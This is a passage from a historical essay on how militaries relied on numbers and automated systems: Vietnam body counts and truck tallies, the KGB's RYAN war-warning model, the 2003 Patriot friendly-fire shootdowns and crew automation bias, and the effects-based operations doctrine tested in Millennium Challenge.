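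If Mark's match is right, however, North Vietnam was importing as many trucks as it lost, which also explains why the tally misled. The campaign was meant to reduce the soldiers and supplies reaching the south, and the number of wrecked trucks was a proxy for that. In 1972 North Vietnamese tanks appeared in South Vietnam after travelling the whole length of the trail undetected. Nalty (2005), in *The War against Trucks*, the Air Force's official history, concluded that the campaign did no more than inconvenience the enemy because of the jungle, the resilience of the North Vietnamese, the limits of the technology and poor knowledge of the trail.

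Enthusiasm for automated surveillance survived these results. In 1970 Westmoreland, by then head of the Army, published a vision of future war in which commanders on a closely watched and automated battlefield would be "continually aware of the entire battlefield panorama" (quoted in Reynolds 2022, *Seeing, Knowing, and Deciding*). Reynolds finds much the same hope in the Pentagon's recent plans to link its forces with AI.

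### Tet and belief in the numbers

At the end of January 1968, during the Tet holiday, communist forces attacked across South Vietnam. The attack did more than any other event to discredit official figures, and it came before the revised hamlet scores and the largest truck claims. At the time, MACV counted 55,744 soldiers in North Vietnamese army units in the south. Within a month its officers had quietly raised the figure to 77,800, and their report does not seem to have reached the White House. By July they put it at 93,501, two-thirds higher than the January count. *The War in Numbers* argues that an honest count in January might have led people to take warnings of an attack more seriously.

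Tet also tested the crossover point. Communist forces suffered very heavy losses that seriously weakened them, so by the body count the Americans were doing better than ever. Yet the communists kept up intense fighting for 21 straight weeks, killing an average of 403 Americans a week. In late February the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff asked President Lyndon Johnson to raise the American force from 506,000 to about 732,000. The request was hard to reconcile with a year of press briefings about a shrinking enemy. Johnson agreed to only a small part of it, and on 31 March he announced that he would not run for re-election.

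The hamlet grades came out of Tet in better condition. They fell with the offensive and recovered afterwards, as a working measure should.

| Date | Hamlets graded A, B or C | Share of all graded hamlets |
|---|---|---|
| January 1967 | 4,700 | 40% |
| January 1968 | 5,331 | 45% |
| May 1968 | 4,679 | 40% |
| January 1969 | 6,851 | 60% |
| January 1970 | 9,174 | 81% |

*The War in Numbers* considers these grades more realistic than either the body count or MACV's estimates of enemy strength. The later gains in the table overstate the improvement in security, because under a policy known as "fast-and-thin" the government tried to establish some control in as many hamlets as possible before strengthening its hold on any of them. In early 1970 fewer than 4 per cent of hamlets had an A.

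Tet damaged trust in the people who produced the figures, but it did not persuade the military to rely on figures less. The military responded to doubtful hamlet grades with a more elaborate calculation, and to the end of the bombing of North Vietnam with a campaign whose success it reported in trucks. *Time* magazine, quoted by History News Network, judged that for each good sign there was a less hopeful one, which made every assessment of the war "self-contradictory". In 1972 North Vietnam invaded with conventional forces, and American officials went back to judging the war mainly by where the front lines stood.

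According to Mushen and Schroden, policymakers and defence leaders were wholly disenchanted with the assessments by the end of the war and dismissed them as invalid and useless. They rejected the hamlet grades, which had tracked the war tolerably well, along with the body count, which was a poor measure of it. The armed forces gave little thought to measuring progress in war until the 1990s, when cheaper computing revived the idea under the name "effects-based assessment".

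## The Soviet computer model for warning of nuclear attack

Soon after the Vietnam War, the KGB, the Soviet security and foreign intelligence service, built a tool to warn Soviet leaders if their country had become weak enough to invite a nuclear attack. Project RYAN, named from the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack", combined a computer model with a worldwide search for signs of war. The KGB's archives remain largely closed, so historians depend on American reports and the files of Soviet allies. They still disagree about how frightened Soviet leaders were and how much RYAN contributed to their fear.

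### Why Soviet leaders feared a surprise attack

The Soviet leaders of around 1980 had lived through Germany's surprise invasion in 1941. *A Cold War Conundrum*, a 1997 CIA monograph, finds that memories of the invasion influenced both their view of the American threat and Project RYAN.

Missile flight times gave Soviet leaders a more practical reason to worry. According to *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, Soviet radars in the 1970s could probably give about 13 minutes' warning of American land-based missiles. New radars and satellites raised that to about 30 minutes by 1983. NATO then prepared to station Pershing II missiles in West Germany, which by Soviet calculations would cut the warning of a strike on Moscow to about eight minutes. The calculation was wrong because sources in the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact credited the missile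 with a range of 2,500 kilometres. Its actual range was 1,800 kilometres, too short to reach Moscow from the planned sites.

American policy also looked threatening. The United States had announced more accurate missiles under Jimmy Carter, and Ronald Reagan began a large military build-up in 1981. That May the KGB's chairman, Yuri Andropov, told a KGB conference that the new administration was actively preparing for war and might strike first with nuclear weapons. He made the search for warning signs the KGB's top priority. In private he could sound less alarmed. He told the East German security minister, Erich Mielke, in July that the United States was "preparing for war, but it is not willing to start a war", according to Simon Miles's *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), which draws on archives across the former Warsaw Pact.

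### A score for Soviet power

Most of what is publicly known about the computer model comes from a partly redacted passage in the board's report. The KGB developed the model in the mid-1970s and began running it in 1979, after telling the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, that it could no longer judge the balance of power without one. The database held 40,000 weighted elements, reportedly chosen from the military, political and economic factors that the Soviets thought decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the state planning agency supplied secret figures on the budget, labour, natural resources and currency reserves.

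The model fixed the combined power of the United States at 100 and expressed Soviet power as a share of it.

| Soviet score | What it meant |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe against an American first strike |
| 45 | The model's result by 1984 |
| Below 40 | Dangerously inferior |

The Politburo reportedly received reports from the model every month. If the score fell below 40, the KGB and the military would tell political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security. According to a partly blacked-out sentence, the Soviet Union would then attack first within a few weeks. But the board found no evidence that the Politburo had made contingency plans based on the model, or that anyone had tied the model to military operations.

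Because the score was a ratio, it could reach the danger line without any hostile act. If American power grew by 4 per cent a year and Soviet power by 2 per cent, a Soviet score of 45 would fall to 40 in about six years, even though the Soviet Union had grown stronger every year. The gap between 45 and 40 was also small for a total built from 40,000 judgements about weight. If the model overstated Soviet power by an eighth, a reported score of 45 meant a true score of 40.

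The larger weakness was how KGB analysts interpreted the score. They assumed that the United States might attack if it gained decisive superiority, so they treated a measure of relative strength as a forecast of American intentions. The model may have been roughly right about strength. American simulations that approximated the model suggested that after a surprise attack Soviet forces could deliver only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads they needed. But the United States had a much greater nuclear advantage in the 1950s and did not attack. Better data on Soviet budgets or missiles could not have tested the assumption, and the KGB could not check the threshold of 40 against past nuclear attacks on a nuclear power, because there had been none.

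### What officers abroad had to watch

From 1981 the project had a second part, a KGB search for signs that an attack was coming. Headquarters sent instructions to its residencies, the KGB stations inside Soviet embassies, first in the United States and then in Western Europe. Soviet military intelligence and allied services joined the search. Some KGB officers in the field thought hasty deadlines had produced badly designed requirements.

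The KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984), a catalogue that survives in East German files, covers politics, the armed forces, intelligence services, civil defence and the economy. Some entries describe things that would have to happen before a nuclear war, such as removing warheads from storage, but others describe events with many ordinary causes, such as a crowded car park at the White House, officials leaving dinners early, former presidents arriving in Washington, campaigns for blood donors, large museums closing and the mass slaughter of livestock.

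A long list of such signs will produce alarms in peacetime. By 1986 the East German catalogue had 292 indicators. If each had a 1 per cent chance of appearing in any fortnight for innocent reasons, and they appeared independently, officers would see about three a fortnight on average and would have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. Analysts could interpret the signs only if they knew how many appeared in a normal fortnight.

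Some of the people running the project understood this. Markus Wolf, who ran foreign intelligence for the Stasi, the East German security ministry, reported in *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (1984) that a KGB general, Shapkin, had warned against being deceived by a large number of indicators. Shapkin wanted a list limited to steps that an attacker could not avoid. The Stasi's *Report on Development and Achieved State of Work Regarding Early Recognition* (1986) stated that analysts could judge unusual events only against a continuous record of the normal situation. Stasi staff had still not decided which indicators were the most telling.

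The same Stasi report proposed additions that made the list harder to contradict, because more activity, less activity and unchanged activity could all be signs of danger. Either a drop or a rise in travel between West Germany and West Berlin would count as a sign of tension. So would a Western intelligence service keeping to its usual routine when the East Germans expected it to become busier.

### How the reports confirmed the fear

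In February 1983 KGB headquarters told the London residency and others in NATO countries to report on RYAN every two weeks, even if they had nothing new. According to the board, the KGB had never before required residencies to report finding nothing. The rule made sense in principle, because a long series of honest reports that nothing had been found would have supplied the missing record of normal conditions.

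Headquarters rewarded alarming reports. None of the political officers who worked on RYAN in London believed that an attack was imminent, and two of them told their chief that Moscow was mistaken. They sent alarming material anyway because headquarters wanted it. In March 1984 the London chief had an officer report a cruise missile exercise at Greenham Common, an air base in southern England. The residency had taken the story from a British newspaper, but sent it to Moscow as a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance". That month a junior officer sent another urgent message after listening to a BBC report. When the residency reported a local campaign for blood donors, headquarters singled it out as especially interesting.

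KGB field reports usually left out their specific sources, so analysts in Moscow could easily mistake a newspaper story for secret intelligence. The board described a "self-reinforcing cycle" in which anxious leaders demanded more reports and the reports made them more anxious. Headquarters treated the volume of reports as evidence about NATO, though much of that volume resulted from its own instructions.

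Most of the detail about London comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer there who was secretly working for British intelligence. Other evidence supports his account of officers' doubts. Wolf later called RYAN a "burdensome waste of time", and Miles quotes a KGB veteran of the Washington embassy who warned against overestimating its importance.

Officers in Vietnam had inflated body counts for superiors who hoped to hear of progress, and RYAN shows that the same pressure can also strengthen a fear. The London officers often missed the fortnightly deadline, and Moscow repeatedly sent reminders. Headquarters treated a missing report as a failure of duty and a report of a blood drive as good work. An officer who expects trouble for staying silent has little reason to report that nothing is happening, even though only that message could correct the fear.

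### Able Archer 83

From 7 to 11 November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an annual exercise in which headquarters practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. If RYAN could push the Soviet Union towards war, this was the most likely occasion. The February instructions had described NATO's nuclear consultations as a probable stage of immediate preparation for an attack, and the exercise rehearsed them. Relations were already very poor, and in September a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board.

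The board concluded that the Soviet military may have seriously feared a real attack under cover of the exercise. The exercise had new features that year, including messages that moved imaginary forces step by step from normal readiness to a general alert. The Soviets flew more than 36 intelligence missions, significantly more than in earlier years. Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert. Some units moved nuclear weapons by helicopter from storage to delivery units, and nearly all other flying stopped from 4 to 10 November. On 8 or 9 November Moscow told its residencies in Western Europe to report on the alert status of American bases.

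On this view, the danger was that NATO might have answered the Soviet alert with its own. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Forces in Europe, saw the increased readiness and advised against matching it. The board thought he was right but credited his decision to instinct, because nobody had warned American officers that Soviet thinking might have changed. It wrote that the United States may have put relations "on a hair trigger". The National Security Archive (2015), a research group that spent 12 years seeking the report's release, says it shows that the war scare was real. The board was more careful, and wrote that the depth of Soviet concern was "difficult to gauge".

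Miles argues that the board lacked evidence from the Soviet side. East German and Czechoslovak intelligence knew the script of the exercise beforehand and described it as a rehearsal. A Stasi spy inside NATO headquarters reported no preparations for war. Soviet officers later recalled listening to the hourly test signal on NATO's nuclear communications and believing they would recognise a real order. The Politburo had held an emergency meeting after the airliner was shot down, but its meetings on 15 and 24 November dealt mainly with domestic matters. By Miles's account, the Warsaw Pact ended its alert on 9 November, the day the exercise moved to the simulated use of nuclear weapons, when leaders expecting a real strike would have had the most reason to stay on alert.

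Miles also questions Gordievsky's evidence. No copy of the telegram of 8 or 9 November has turned up in the archives, and KGB officials who were in Washington do not remember one. The historian Mark Kramer suggests that Gordievsky misinterpreted rumours that KGB sources had passed on about the exercise.

Miles's evidence is stronger on the leaders than on the air bases. Some of the officials who later denied any alarm had helped to run the system and had reason to make it look calm. Missile crews heard that the risk of attack was higher because of the Soviet national holiday on 7 November, but a holiday does not easily explain moving nuclear weapons by helicopter. But the board itself reported that only the top political leaders could release the codes needed to launch strategic missiles, and that similar controls covered other nuclear forces. A pre-emptive strike would therefore have needed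 their decision, and nothing in the available record shows them considering one. Andropov, by then the Soviet leader, was gravely ill and absent from the Politburo, so there may have been discussions that no minutes recorded, though his bodyguards recalled no emergency visits to his bedside.

### What the model changed

RYAN took up Soviet intelligence officers' time in many countries, drew in the East German and Czechoslovak services, and by August 1984 had 300 positions set aside for it within the KGB. But nobody has shown that the model's score changed a Politburo decision. The board, which was otherwise inclined to take the war scare seriously, wrote that the model's influence there "is not clear". It suspected that a computer model would have appealed to Soviet leaders because almost all of them had trained as engineers, but it gave no example of a leader acting on the score.

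Soviet forces prepared for a surprise attack in these years. The navy ordered missile submarines under repair to be ready to launch within 48 hours instead of eight days, and in January 1983 the military added a new alert condition for a surprise attack already in progress. The model's warnings could explain these steps, but so could the fear of a surprise attack that had led the KGB to start the project. The first changes to submarine readiness date from 1980, before Andropov ordered the worldwide search for signs of an attack.

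The sources also differ on how finished the tool was. The board describes a working model by 1979, while Miles describes a research project and quotes Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of KGB foreign intelligence, telling the Stasi in October 1983 that the "central and fundamental decisions" had not yet been taken. According to Wolf's note, the KGB set up a dedicated RYAN division only in July 1984. In 1986 the Stasi was still planning how to use computers for early warning.

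Both accounts could be true if one name covered two tools, a model that scored national power and an unfinished system for combining the indicators. The East German papers discuss indicators at length but do not mention a score for Soviet power. If there were two tools, Miles has shown that no computer could have raised an alarm over Able Archer, but not whether the monthly score worried the Politburo. The score tracked slow changes in budgets and weapons, so it could not have identified an attack in a particular week.

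By late 1984 Moscow's fear of an attack had faded. The attack it had expected for more than two years had not come, and some of the most suspicious leaders had died or lost their posts. Officers in the London residency welcomed RYAN's decline because it made Moscow less likely to misread American actions. In January 1985 the residency's acting head raised the subject with a senior friend at headquarters, who replied with a Russian expletive. But RYAN still ranked third among the KGB's intelligence priorities in 1989, and the KGB ended it only in late 1991, about a month before the Soviet Union collapsed.

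## Patriot air defence and trust in automatic classification

The computer in Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, classifies approaching objects, and crews sometimes have only seconds to overrule it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries mistook two friendly aircraft for enemy missiles and destroyed them, killing three airmen. Investigators blamed overly broad criteria in the classification software, broken equipment and poorly planned air routes. They also found that the Army had taught crews to trust the computer and had given them little practice in recognising its mistakes.

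### How Patriot classifies a track

Patriot's radar follows each object in the air as a "track". The computer classifies the track by comparing its speed, height and path with stored criteria for different threats, then shows the operators a symbol for the assigned type. These types include tactical ballistic missiles, which fall steeply at high speed, and anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal and so fly straight at the battery.

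The computer also uses "identification friend or foe" (IFF), in which the battery sends a coded radio query that a friendly aircraft's equipment should answer automatically. A missing reply counts towards a hostile classification, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises a British inquiry into one of the 2003 losses. But a friendly aircraft will also fail to reply if its equipment is broken.

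Patriot fires in semi-automatic mode only if an operator authorises the launch, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. An operator who hesitates in automatic mode therefore allows the launch. Operators can still abort a missile in flight.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, started working on Patriot in the late 1970s. A contractor's engineer told him that the logic of its automatic mode came from Safeguard, a defence against long-range nuclear missiles that the United States operated briefly in the 1970s. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) considered a nearly independent computer reasonable for Safeguard, which would have fought at the edge of space in the first minutes of a nuclear war. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft share the sky with enemy ones. Early studies found its software "brittle", meaning it could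 not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews in its guidance not to use automatic mode.

### The Gulf War and the claims of success

The Army began upgrading Patriot in 1988 to hit short-range ballistic missiles, and in 1991 crews used it against the Scuds that Iraq fired at Saudi Arabia and Israel. Crews switched to automatic mode because intercepting a Scud involves too many steps in too little time for people to direct each one.

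The Army's project manager for Patriot said that it had succeeded against 70 per cent of the Scuds. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, testified in April 1992 that the two main documents behind the figure did not support it (*Operation Desert Storm*, 1992). The Army later estimated that Patriots had destroyed the Scud's warhead in 52 per cent of engagements.

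That September GAO reported that only about 9 per cent of engagements had strong evidence of a kill, such as a disabled Scud with Patriot fragments embedded in it. Another 16 per cent had weaker evidence, such as radar data showing that the Patriot had come close. If there were 46 engagements, as one critical analysis assumed, about four had strong evidence and about seven had weaker evidence. The Army had not collected the data needed to tell whether Patriot destroyed the other Scuds, so the 9 per cent figure is not an estimate of how often Patriot worked.

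The Army's evaluators also counted it as a sign of success when a Scud broke up and its warhead landed as a dud. But some Scuds that no Patriot had engaged did the same, so the same debris could result from an interception or from a badly made missile.

Theodore Postol, an MIT scientist, went much further than GAO. He studied 140 videos, mostly from television crews, and concluded that Patriot had destroyed no Scud warheads and had not reduced damage in the areas it defended. The Army rejected this. Experts from universities, industry and government told GAO that television pictures could not reliably show hits and misses because they lacked depth and were often of poor quality. That objection weakens Postol's claim that there were no kills, but it does not support the Army's figure. Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues (1999), in *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War*,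 were still reviewing the argument eight years after the war.

One undisputed failure occurred at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, where a Patriot battery failed to intercept a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to a software error that made tracking less accurate the longer the computer ran. The battery had been running for more than 100 hours, so the system searched for the Scud in the wrong part of the sky. Two weeks earlier, Army officials had received Israeli data showing a loss of accuracy.

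The dispute over Patriot's performance in the 1991 Gulf War concerned only whether it hit the missiles it fired at. Even a perfect interception rate would have shown little about whether it could tell a missile from a friendly aircraft. Crews reported close calls with friendly aircraft during the war, but none of those incidents ended in a shootdown. The Army nevertheless became more confident in the automatic mode as a whole and dropped its earlier caution.

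*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of the Army's programme for fitting equipment to soldiers, reports that Patriot's culture then came to emphasise "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". The Army cut crews' training and put less experienced soldiers at the controls. A series of tests showed that the software sometimes misclassified tracks, but that information did not reach training or procedures. Developers assumed that operators would catch the errors, and nobody tested whether they could. Hawley had warned against this course in an unpublished paper in 1992. After the 2003 shootdowns, a senior warrant officer on the investigating team said that the paper had "predicted everything that happened".

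### The Tornado

Shortly before midnight GMT on 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. As it began to descend, a nearby Patriot crew watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and received no reply. The track met every criterion for an anti-radiation missile, so they fired in self-defence. The pilot and navigator died instantly.

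The Ministry of Defence summary lists many contributory causes, several of them outside the crew's control. Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types in use around the world. The British board thought the criteria should have matched the known Iraqi threat much more closely. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. An IFF reply would have prevented the launch. The published route home took no account of where the Patriot batteries were.

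The battery also lacked a second way of checking. It could query aircraft with an encrypted IFF code, but nobody had loaded the simpler code that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery could reach its battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with another battery.

The British board found that the crew had obeyed their rules of engagement, and blamed the rules for not being robust enough. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command's investigation also found that the crew had followed procedures. But the British board also blamed firing doctrine and crew training. Crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They practised recognising generic threats but not threats specific to Iraq, and they did not practise spotting false alarms.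 If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

It is uncertain how long the crew could have waited. According to the British summary, they had about one minute to decide, while Hawley puts it at less than ten seconds. These figures may measure different intervals. A minute might have been enough to ask the neighbouring battery what it could see, but ten seconds would have left time for little more than accepting or rejecting the symbol.

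### The F-16 and the F/A-18

Later that month a Patriot battery mistakenly tracked an American F-16 fighter, and this time the aircraft attacked first. Fox News reported that the fighter bombed the battery's radar. According to the public summary by the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, the pilot mistook the battery for an enemy missile site. The summary does not describe what the battery's operators or the pilot saw on their displays, and the full report is secret. The available evidence shows that misidentification happened in both directions, but it reveals little about the crew's judgement.

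Pilots knew that Patriots might shoot them down by mistake. Lieutenant Nathan White, who flew an F/A-18 from the carrier USS Kitty Hawk, named Patriot missiles as one of his top concerns in his last e-mail home, according to UPI (2003). On 2 April a Patriot killed him near Karbala, in central Iraq.

Accounts of that night differ on who or what fired. According to Central Command, as reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which labelled the track a missile. Seconds later a second battery also detected a missile and concluded that it was the target. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident", and the centre ordered two launches.

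In Hawley's version, after the loss of the Tornado, units left Patriot in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby so that commanders could take a second look before anything fired. When a missile track appeared, the officer directing the battalion's fire ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to "ready". The officer meant only to prepare, but had forgotten or did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles. The first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. Hawley says that there was no ballistic missile and that electromagnetic interference between radars had created the track. The interceptor switched on its own seeker to search for a missile and detected White's aircraft.

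According to Central Command, people decided to launch because two mistaken reports agreed, whereas in Hawley's account nobody knowingly gave an order to fire. Hawley's account is more detailed and, unlike the released summary, explains how a false track could lead to a death. If interference caused both batteries' reports, their agreement was much weaker evidence than it seemed, because a single fault had produced both. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought the board was judging in hindsight, and Central Command said no disciplinary action was warranted.

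### Why crews did not overrule the computer

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, Texas, asked Hawley's laboratory how crews could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He worried about the crews' "absolute trust in automation". Hawley's team spent months reading the investigations, interviewing staff and watching crews train.

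They traced the problem to decisions made years earlier, when designers automated whatever they could and left operators to supervise the rest without finding out whether people could do that job. Supervising is harder than it looks because operators must stay alert while nothing happens, then quickly understand a situation they had no part in creating. The team concluded that crews had shown automation bias, which psychologists have also studied in controlled experiments.

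Training made the bias worse. Crews rehearsed routines until they could perform them without mistakes, and the Army treated this as proof that they were ready to fight. The Army's own board criticised these "rote drills" and thought Patriot too lethal for crews with such limited training. A drill with a known correct answer cannot teach an operator to doubt the symbol on the screen. By Hawley's account, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, whatever mode it is set to. The Tornado shootdown fits this description, since the crew launched the missile themselves but followed the system's classification.

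Hawley had a stake in these findings, having predicted the trouble in 1992, but the British board and the Defense Science Board also found that the Army trained operators to trust the software. American and British investigators shared evidence on the Tornado, so the inquiries were not fully independent. But the investigators had different interests, and none of them blamed only the crews.

### The case for trusting the system

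Crews also had good reasons to trust Patriot. In 2003, they fired at all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas. The Defense Science Board counted eight certain interceptions and one probable, and those missiles caused no coalition deaths. Commanders feared chemical warheads and wanted the missiles destroyed at high altitude. This left crews less time to decide, and an operator who demanded proof before each launch could have let a missile through.

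Hawley accepts this argument in the case of large missile attacks, which can overwhelm people who insist on approving every shot. He calls that error "under-trust". The Defense Science Board similarly thought a largely automatic protocol suited heavy attacks but was a poor match for Iraq, where coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

A very low error rate can still be dangerous. Two wrongful shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,500, but Patriot made only 11 engagements in the war, so 18 per cent of them hit friendly aircraft. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and Patriot had made the same two mistakes, the share of mistaken engagements would have been about 0.2 per cent, with no change in the software. Crews who had learned from the Gulf War to expect a missile whenever they saw a missile symbol were assuming that there would be many real missiles.

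The board criticised identification equipment most harshly. The encrypted IFF system "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it permanently. It also found that Patriot, radar aircraft and warships were far from sharing a common picture of the sky. Even a crew trained to question the computer would have needed better information to judge its classifications.

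### What changed and what lasted

After White's death the Air Force, which controls Patriot units' operations, took away the units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. The units needed specific permission for each shot, and ballistic missiles usually arrive too quickly for that. Hawley says this effectively took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles at the areas Patriot defended. The Air Force still held the authority to fire in 2017.

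The Army found a better remedy than putting launchers on standby. *Not by widgets alone* (Hawley, Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes a new feature called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator to explicitly approve each engagement. The Army also added more oversight of the decisions that lead to a launch. Instructors began to include situations like those of 2003 and to teach trainees how to question the computer's classification. Hawley thinks the most important change is that the Army accepted that the system is sometimes wrong.

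Training changed less. During a 2006 test of software meant to fix the problems of 2003, Hawley found that mistaken shootdowns and the conditions that lead to them were "all-too-frequent". Test staff made the scenarios easier when crews did poorly, and the request to release the software to units mostly left out the problems with operators. This was partly because evaluators could require a repair plan for a hardware fault but had no authority to require one from the commands responsible for training.

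Hawley's team then showed the air defence school a different way to train, in which crews deliberately practised hard cases with expert instructors. The results were good, and units became able to buy the extra training equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which the team thought mattered more. Personnel rules also moved soldiers on before they became expert. Hawley's research suggested that reaching even a basic professional level took several years.

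The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, reached a similar conclusion in its report for fiscal year 2013, writing that training "remains inadequate" to prepare operators for complex engagements, as it had been in two earlier tests. Before the latest test, the Army had transferred many of the test unit's experienced operators to units that were deploying. In 2017 Hawley reported that errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests when events departed from the script.

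Crews of other air defence systems have since made similar mistakes. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that an investigation found a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment behind the incident. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15E fighters, according to *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026), which does not name the weapon. In December 2026, after an American aircraft shot down an American F-16, the Pentagon announced that it would replace the term "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting".

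## Effects-based operations and their withdrawal

Around 2000, part of the American military set out to describe whole enemy countries in a database, from their power grids to their leaders' allies, so that staff could work out which actions would make an enemy give in. The database served a doctrine called effects-based operations. U.S. Joint Forces Command, the headquarters responsible for new ideas about how the services should fight together, promoted the doctrine for about eight years, then banned both the doctrine and its vocabulary in August 2008.

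### Choosing targets by their effects

A planner using the doctrine starts from the result a commander wants and works back to the actions that might produce it. If the aim is to keep enemy aircraft on the ground, cutting off their fuel may work as well as destroying them.

Effects-based operations began as an Air Force idea. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Assault on EBO* (2013), a history told from the airmen's side, traces it to Colonel John Warden, who held that an enemy is a system with a few vital parts and that attackers should strike those first. Lieutenant Colonel David Deptula, the main planner of the air attacks in the 1991 Gulf War, gave the first attack plan a column headed "effects". Aircraft struck about 150 sets of targets on the opening day. Some Iraqi power stations shut down to avoid attack, which cut the power as the planners wanted, without a raid.

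Effects of this kind are fairly easy to predict and check, because engineers know how a power grid behaves. Joint Forces Command, which took on the job of "transforming" the armed forces in 1999, also wanted to anticipate how leaders and whole societies would react, using a procedure that any headquarters could follow.

### A database of the enemy

U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Doctrinal Implications of Operational Net Assessment (ONA)* (2004), a pamphlet for doctrine writers, describes the command's procedure. Analysts divided the enemy into six systems: political, military, economic, social, infrastructure and information. Within each system they identified nodes, meaning the people, places or physical things the system depended on, and the links between them. For each effect a commander might want, they listed the nodes that could bring it about, the actions to take against each node, the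 likely side effects and the resources required. In a crisis, planners could look up an effect and find options already worked out.

The pamphlet's example concerns an imaginary waterway, the Straits of Hondo. Planners state the effect they want as enemy behaviour, such as the enemy not laying mines there. The database might then list the minelayers' ports and airfields, which could be bombed from the air. It might also list the leaders of the enemy country and its neighbours, whom diplomats could press because mines would hurt their countries' trade.

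Staff tracked progress with two kinds of measure, usually numerical. Measures of performance recorded whether a unit had carried out its task, such as hitting the port, and measures of effectiveness recorded whether the enemy's behaviour had changed. The pamphlet acknowledged that effectiveness was hard to judge, asking how a commander would know that the enemy had decided not to lay mines. A strait would be free of mines whether the enemy had abandoned the plan or only postponed it.

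One database could take up to a year to build. It also required cooperation from civilian agencies and software for tracing causes and effects, and the writers doubted that either would be available soon. Expectations were high nonetheless. In AFCEA's *Facing the Challenges of The New Millennium*, an interview about the command's work in 2002, a general asked how one could "know more about the adversary than he knows about himself".

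### From a power station to a surrender

Suppose planners want an enemy general to surrender, and the database suggests bombing a power station. For the bombing to work, four things must happen in turn. The table shows two hypothetical planners' estimates of the chance of each step, given that the earlier ones have happened.

| Link | How it could fail | Doubtful planner | Hopeful planner |
|---|---|---|---|
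| The strike cuts off the district's electricity | Engineers bring in power from elsewhere | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| The command post stops working | It has a generator | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Units without orders stop fighting | Their officers already know what to do | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| The general surrenders | The general prefers to fight on with fewer troops | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| All four links hold | | 0.05 | 0.30 |

The planners never differ by more than 0.3 on a single link, yet one puts the chance that the strike produces a surrender at 5% and the other at 30%. Satellite images could settle the first link by showing which streets go dark. The second depends on a generator that the planners may not have spotted. The last two depend on people, who can change their minds after the bombs fall. Cherwell's wartime estimate similarly combined good figures for houses destroyed per ton of bombs with a guess that homeless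 Germans would give in.

Adding data to the database improves the early links in the causal chain most. A staff that reports what it can measure will also report mainly on the first link, and readers can easily mistake a chart of falling electricity output for evidence of progress towards surrender.

### Van Riper's attack on the fleet

Joint Forces Command tested the doctrine and its database in July and August 2002 in Millennium Challenge, a $250 million exercise that Congress had ordered. The exercise combined 13,500 service members with computer simulations in a scenario set in 2007. Lieutenant General B. B. Bell led an American side of 350 people against a renegade commander in the Persian Gulf. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, played the renegade with a staff of 90. Van Riper had ridiculed the thinking behind such concepts since the 1990s, and the command's head,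 General Buck Kernan, chose him partly because he was controversial.

According to Zenko (2015), in *Millennium Challenge*, the American side opened with an ultimatum that ended in a demand for surrender. Van Riper expected an attack, so he struck first. His forces fired missiles from land, from merchant ships and from aircraft flying low without using their radios, while speedboats full of explosives rammed the fleet. They sank 19 ships, including the aircraft carrier, in what Van Riper remembered as five or ten minutes.

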